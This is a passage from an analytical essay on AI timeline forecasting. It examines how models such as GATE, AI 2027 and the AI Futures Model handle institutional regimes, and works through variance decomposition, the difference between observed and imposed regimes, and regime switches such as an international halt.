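His later Full Takeoff Model comes closer to including a change of regime. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a date when people "wake up" to the economic potential of AI and start investing more. AI's own progress triggers this switch in funding. The model gave a median date of 2045 when its builders varied all the inputs at random. The AI Futures Project says that Davidson's preferred settings gave 2040. It also says that compute and algorithms improved faster than the builders expected, and that newer data on both move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

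*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model, which adds a cost for expanding quickly. Chips and other capital cost more per unit when they are built faster, as they would if companies had to wait for factories and permits. Users can change this extra cost, for example by lowering it to represent a government that approves power plants quickly, but the setting doesn't specify why the cost is lower.

### Scripts and simulations

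*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts government actions in by hand. In its scenario, China starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026, and the Defense Department begins contracting with the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, late that year. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from about a fifth to a half.

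A scripted scenario gives each political event a date but no probability. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project checked one such scenario against events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed it described. As far as the group could tell, the Chinese merger in the scenario had not happened. This is only one scenario, but its writers forecast the technology much better than a government's actions.

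The same group's AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different settings. Its main inputs are compute, human research staff and the work that AI takes over from them. Since August it has also explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, partly to test policies that reduce compute for AI development. A user can now see how a law that does this would change the date when advanced AI arrives in the model. The group doesn't estimate how likely such a law is to pass, and its published forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns.

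| Model | What stands in for the regime | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of the largest training run | Who pays, and whether anyone may stop the run |
| Davidson's priors, 2021 | Attempts per year | Any difference between a merger and a bigger budget |
| Full Takeoff Model | Date when investors wake up | Laws that limit training |
| GATE | Cost of expanding quickly | Changes in who controls the chips |
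| *AI 2027* | Scripted events | Anything outside the two endings |
| AI Futures Model, 2026 | Growth of compute and staff, and the share of compute used for research | The chance that a regime changes |

Good management hardly appears in these models. The nearest thing is research taste in the AI Futures Model, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A user who thought a government laboratory would choose experiments badly could lower this value, but would have to guess by how much.

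### Adding up the regimes

Let T be the date when a milestone arrives and R the institutional regime. The overall forecast is an average of the forecasts for each regime, weighted by how likely the regimes are:

P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(R) · P(T ≤ t | R)

Suppose that under private competition a milestone arrives in January 2033 on average, with a standard deviation of three years and a bell-shaped distribution. The chance that it arrives by January 2030 is 16%. Suppose also that there is a 34% chance of a national project, as the workshop on AIR-10 estimated, and that a project would make the average date a year earlier. With a project, the chance of arrival by January 2030 is 25%. The overall chance is (0.66 × 16%) + (0.34 × 25%), or about 19%.

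To find out how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the regime, a forecaster can split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | R)] + Var(E[T | R])

E[Var(T | R)] is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the regime. Var(E[T | R]) is the uncertainty that comes from the regimes having different average dates. With two regimes, it equals p(1 − p)d², where p is the chance of one regime and d is the difference between their average dates in years.

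In the example, the remaining uncertainty is 3² = 9. For a one-year difference the regime adds 0.34 × 0.66 × 1² ≈ 0.22, which is about 2% of the total. For a five-year difference it adds 5.6, or about 38%. The same formula gives the other rows here:

| Alternative to private competition | Chance | Difference in average date | Share of variance due to the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project, small gain | 34% | 6 months | Under 1% |
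| National project, larger gain | 34% | 1 year | 2% |
| National project, very large gain | 34% | 5 years | 38% |
| Funding collapse | 10% | 4 years | 14% |
| International halt | 5% | 10 years | 35% |
| International halt | 20% | 10 years | 64% |

The four-year figure is the delay that Whitfill and colleagues found for month-long tasks if compute growth slows, and the ten-year figure comes from the story in *AI 2040*. The chances of a collapse and a halt are only illustrations.

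Because the formula squares the difference in dates, the size of an effect matters much more than its probability. A 5% chance of a ten-year halt adds nearly as much uncertainty as a 34% chance of a five-year speedup. A forecaster with time to study one alternative regime should therefore probably study an international halt, even if a national project seems much more likely.

### How far to trust the percentages

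The results in that table depend heavily on the three-year standard deviation. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder had 3¼ years between its early and late dates, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 years on a bell curve. With that spread, a one-year difference between regimes accounts for 12% of the variance instead of 2%. Lifland's range was 43 years, or a standard deviation of about 17, so even a five-year difference accounts for only 2%. Both forecasts have long late tails, so the bell curve is a rough fit, but someone who is confident about the technology's timing clearly has more reason to care about the regime.

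The variance is also undefined if AI might never reach the milestone, since the average date is then infinite. A forecaster can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of arrival by a few fixed dates, which can also show effects that the variance understates. In the example, a one-year gain explained only 2% of the variance but raised the chance of arrival by January 2030 from 16% to 25%, which would matter a great deal to someone trying to finish security work by then.

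The branches also have to cover more than one country, because the milestone arrives when the fastest country reaches it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. By those estimates, an American halt alone would delay the milestone by about a year, while an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades. A halt in one country therefore belongs with the small effects in the table, and an international halt needs its own branch.

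### Seeing a project and launching one

The average arrival date of AGI in futures with a national project can be very different from the date that would result if a government launched one. Aschenbrenner expects governments to step in because private laboratories have nearly built AGI. If he is right, news of a project is evidence that AGI was already close.

Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be two years away or ten, and only insiders can tell which. The government starts a project in 60% of the futures where AI is near and 10% of those where it is far, and the project always makes AI arrive six months sooner. A project then exists in 35% of futures, and AI was already near in six out of seven of those. The average wait is 2.6 years with a project and 7.5 years without one. An outsider who compared these averages would think the project saved almost five years, about ten times the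 real effect.

Statisticians separate the two by writing P(T ≤ t | R) for the chance that AI arrives by time t when a regime is observed, and P(T ≤ t | do(R)) for the chance if someone imposed that regime. The sum over regimes uses the first. In the example, the chance that AI arrives within 21 months is 30%, all of it from near futures with a project. A forecaster who put the effect of launching a project into the sum would get only 17.5%, because they would be ignoring that projects tend to start in near futures. An official deciding whether to launch a project needs the effect of launching it, which is six months.

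The share of variance has the same weakness. In this example, uncertainty about whether there will be a project accounts for about a third of the variance, although the project hardly changes the date. So a regime that explains much of the uncertainty may have little effect on the date and be useful only as a warning sign.

The bias can also run the other way. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of starting a project in any given year, however close AI is. It will have started one in 19% of futures where AI takes two years and in 65% of those where it takes ten, because there was more time. Projects would then be correlated with late AI. This problem is well known in medical research, where patients who live longer have more time to receive a treatment, which can make the treatment look better than it is. A government could also start a project because investors had given up, and that too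 would make national projects look as if they delay AI.

The AI Futures Project did both kinds of calculation in 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, a figure they derived from METR's report. In those futures, their median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 times in May. Filtering like this is a good way to learn from evidence, but to estimate the effect of a law, the group instead changed only the compute available in the simulation. Filtering for futures that contained the law would have mixed its effect with the effects of whatever led to its passage.

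### When the regime changes partway

The sum treats the regime as fixed from the start. But private companies could stay in charge for three years before a government stopped them. A forecaster can model such changes with a yearly rate, the chance that a regime ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the current speed of research, and each year there is a 10% chance of a lasting agreement that cuts that speed to a third from the end of that year.

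| When the agreement starts | Chance | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 10% | 10 |
| After 2 years | 9% | 8 |
| After 3 years | 8.1% | 6 |
| Too late to matter, or never | 72.9% | 4 |

The average is 5.1 years, so the possibility of an agreement adds about 13 months. If the model instead drew the regime at the start, with the same 27% chance of an agreement, research in the futures with an agreement would run at a third of the speed from the first day, and the milestone would take 12 years. The average delay would be 2.2 years, twice as long. Ignoring the date of the switch overstates the effect of a later regime, especially when the milestone is close.

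The yearly rate at which projects start could rise after an accident, an election or a very capable new model. The Full Takeoff Model's wake-up is a switch of this kind. Letting the rate depend on AI progress also handles much of the difference between seeing a project launch and launching one, because the simulation then includes the reason projects tend to start in futures where advanced AI is close.

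Leaving a regime is harder to model than entering it. A slowdown stops researchers from using chips, but factories may keep making them. If the stock of chips doubled every year during a three-year agreement, companies would have eight times as many when it ended. Under Gan's square-root rule, capability research could then restart at nearly three times its old speed. The AI Futures Project worries that this unused compute could lead to very fast progress once an agreement dissolved, so its *AI 2040* story includes a threat by each side to destroy the other's chips. A model with regime switching therefore has to track how many chips exist as well as how many are in use, or it will overestimate how long an agreement delays advanced AI.

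### The case against more branches

The most serious objection to this is that forecasters would have to make up the numbers. Six regimes that could each turn into any of the others would need 30 yearly rates, and nobody has good data for any of them. Timeline models already have this problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and eight in its own. It also says that changing one parameter, which controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project calls many of its parameter values intuitive guesses.

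Errors in the technical part of a model are also often bigger than the effect of a regime such as a consortium. When the group rebuilt its model in 2025, the improvements moved its median for full automation of coding by three to five years, more than the new evidence did. Even Kokotajlo's August settings gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's November report implied.

Leaving a regime out of a model is also a guess, because it sets the regime's probability to zero. But this only justifies adding regimes that could make a big difference to the forecast. Going by the variance calculation, a model probably needs only private competition, a lasting international slowdown and a collapse of funding, which together require at most six yearly transition rates. It could treat a national project as a shift of several months in the arrival date under private competition until there is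 better evidence that the effect is larger.

It can also be unclear whether an existing forecast already includes some of these possibilities, as it was with the AI Futures Project's forecasts until August. If a forecaster has included a 5% chance of a halt without saying so, and someone else adds a 20% chance on top, the combined forecast has a 24% chance of a halt, a figure neither of them believes. Measured trends can already reflect policy too. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, so a forecaster who measured progress that autumn and then subtracted something for voluntary restraint might count that restraint twice.

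This problem is fairly easy to fix. Forecasters can say which regime their dates assume, as the AI Futures Project now does, and remove other influences from those dates before adding the branches. They should do the same for speedups. They can model a merger of laboratories as more compute or as an earlier date, but if they do both, they will count the benefit twice.

Putting institutions into a timeline model is worth the trouble even if the chance of a slightly faster national project hardly moves the average date. An official who decides whether to launch a project that saves six months is choosing between two dates six months apart, and an average over futures is little help with that choice. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that decision-makers learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether they could change it. They think this is partly why officials have made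 so little use of forecasts.

Conditional forecasts have another advantage when the forecaster wants to change the outcome. In the same post that gave 2027 as the likely date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments did what they asked, an unconditional forecast would look mistaken, while their conditional one would not apply.

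Nobody can grade a conditional forecast if its condition fails. A forecaster who published only the full-speed date could explain away any late arrival by pointing to a slowdown somewhere. Publishing a date for each main regime, along with the regimes' probabilities, would fix this. Readers could then check the date for whichever regime held and grade the probabilities separately.

### What to measure

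The most useful number to measure may be how strongly research speed depends on compute. Gan's square-root rule amounts to an elasticity of 0.5. Under that rule, a law that left capability research with a tenth of its compute stretched an 18-month development period to 33 months. The same law would stretch it to 29 months with an elasticity of 0.3, or 35 months with an elasticity of 0.7. Companies could measure the elasticity by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute for a few months and comparing their progress. They could also publish what happened when a safety rule took chips away from one kind of work.

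A related number to estimate is how much safety research helps companies build more capable models. When the AI Futures Project simulated its proposed limits, it assumed that the 25% of compute set aside for published safety work would help capability research as much as another 5% of a company's compute, effectively doubling the 5% the rule leaves for capability research. In Gan's example, this would shorten the period from 33 months to 28, canceling a third of the delay. Outside auditors could estimate the effect by checking how often companies used published safety results in new models.

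Forecasters also need to measure more accurately how much AI already speeds up its own development. In August the AI Futures Project took the speedup of coding, subtracted one, and assumed that the result doubles at a steady rate until coding is 20 times as fast, about the level of an Automated Coder. (The complete model allows the doubling to get faster.) Kokotajlo's median estimate was a twofold speedup at present, with a doubling every five months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup in an April survey, which would move the date to autumn 2027. A METR study found a speedup as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest believable value, and which would move the date to spring 2030. Uncertainty about this one measurement therefore shifts the forecast by up to two and a half years, several times as much as anyone expects merging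 the laboratories to save.

The best evidence on the effects of a merger itself would be how long laboratories take to start working together. Anthropic's rental of xAI's data center is a small test. The number of weeks between signing the agreement and running Anthropic's software at full efficiency on those chips would give some indication of how long a government would wait for a joint training run. The companies presumably know that number.

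Estimating the chance of each regime is a job for forecasters, who could improve on the AIR-10 workshop with little extra effort. The workshop's organizers could ask the same kind of panel to divide 100 points among combinations of regime and date, such as a national project before 2029 or private companies after 2032. The answers would give the full forecast for each regime and show whether the panel associated national projects with earlier AI. The organizers could also ask how the date would change if the president launched a project tomorrow for reasons unrelated to progress in AI, to isolate the effect of the launch.

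Short-dated questions would help forecasters estimate the yearly rates. Examples are whether Congress will appropriate money for a frontier training run in the next financial year, and whether the government will order a company to cut its research compute. If forecasters answered such questions every year, other people could check after a few years whether events given a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time. If AI reaches these milestones in 2027, there won't be time for that check, and the early rates will have to rest on judgment.
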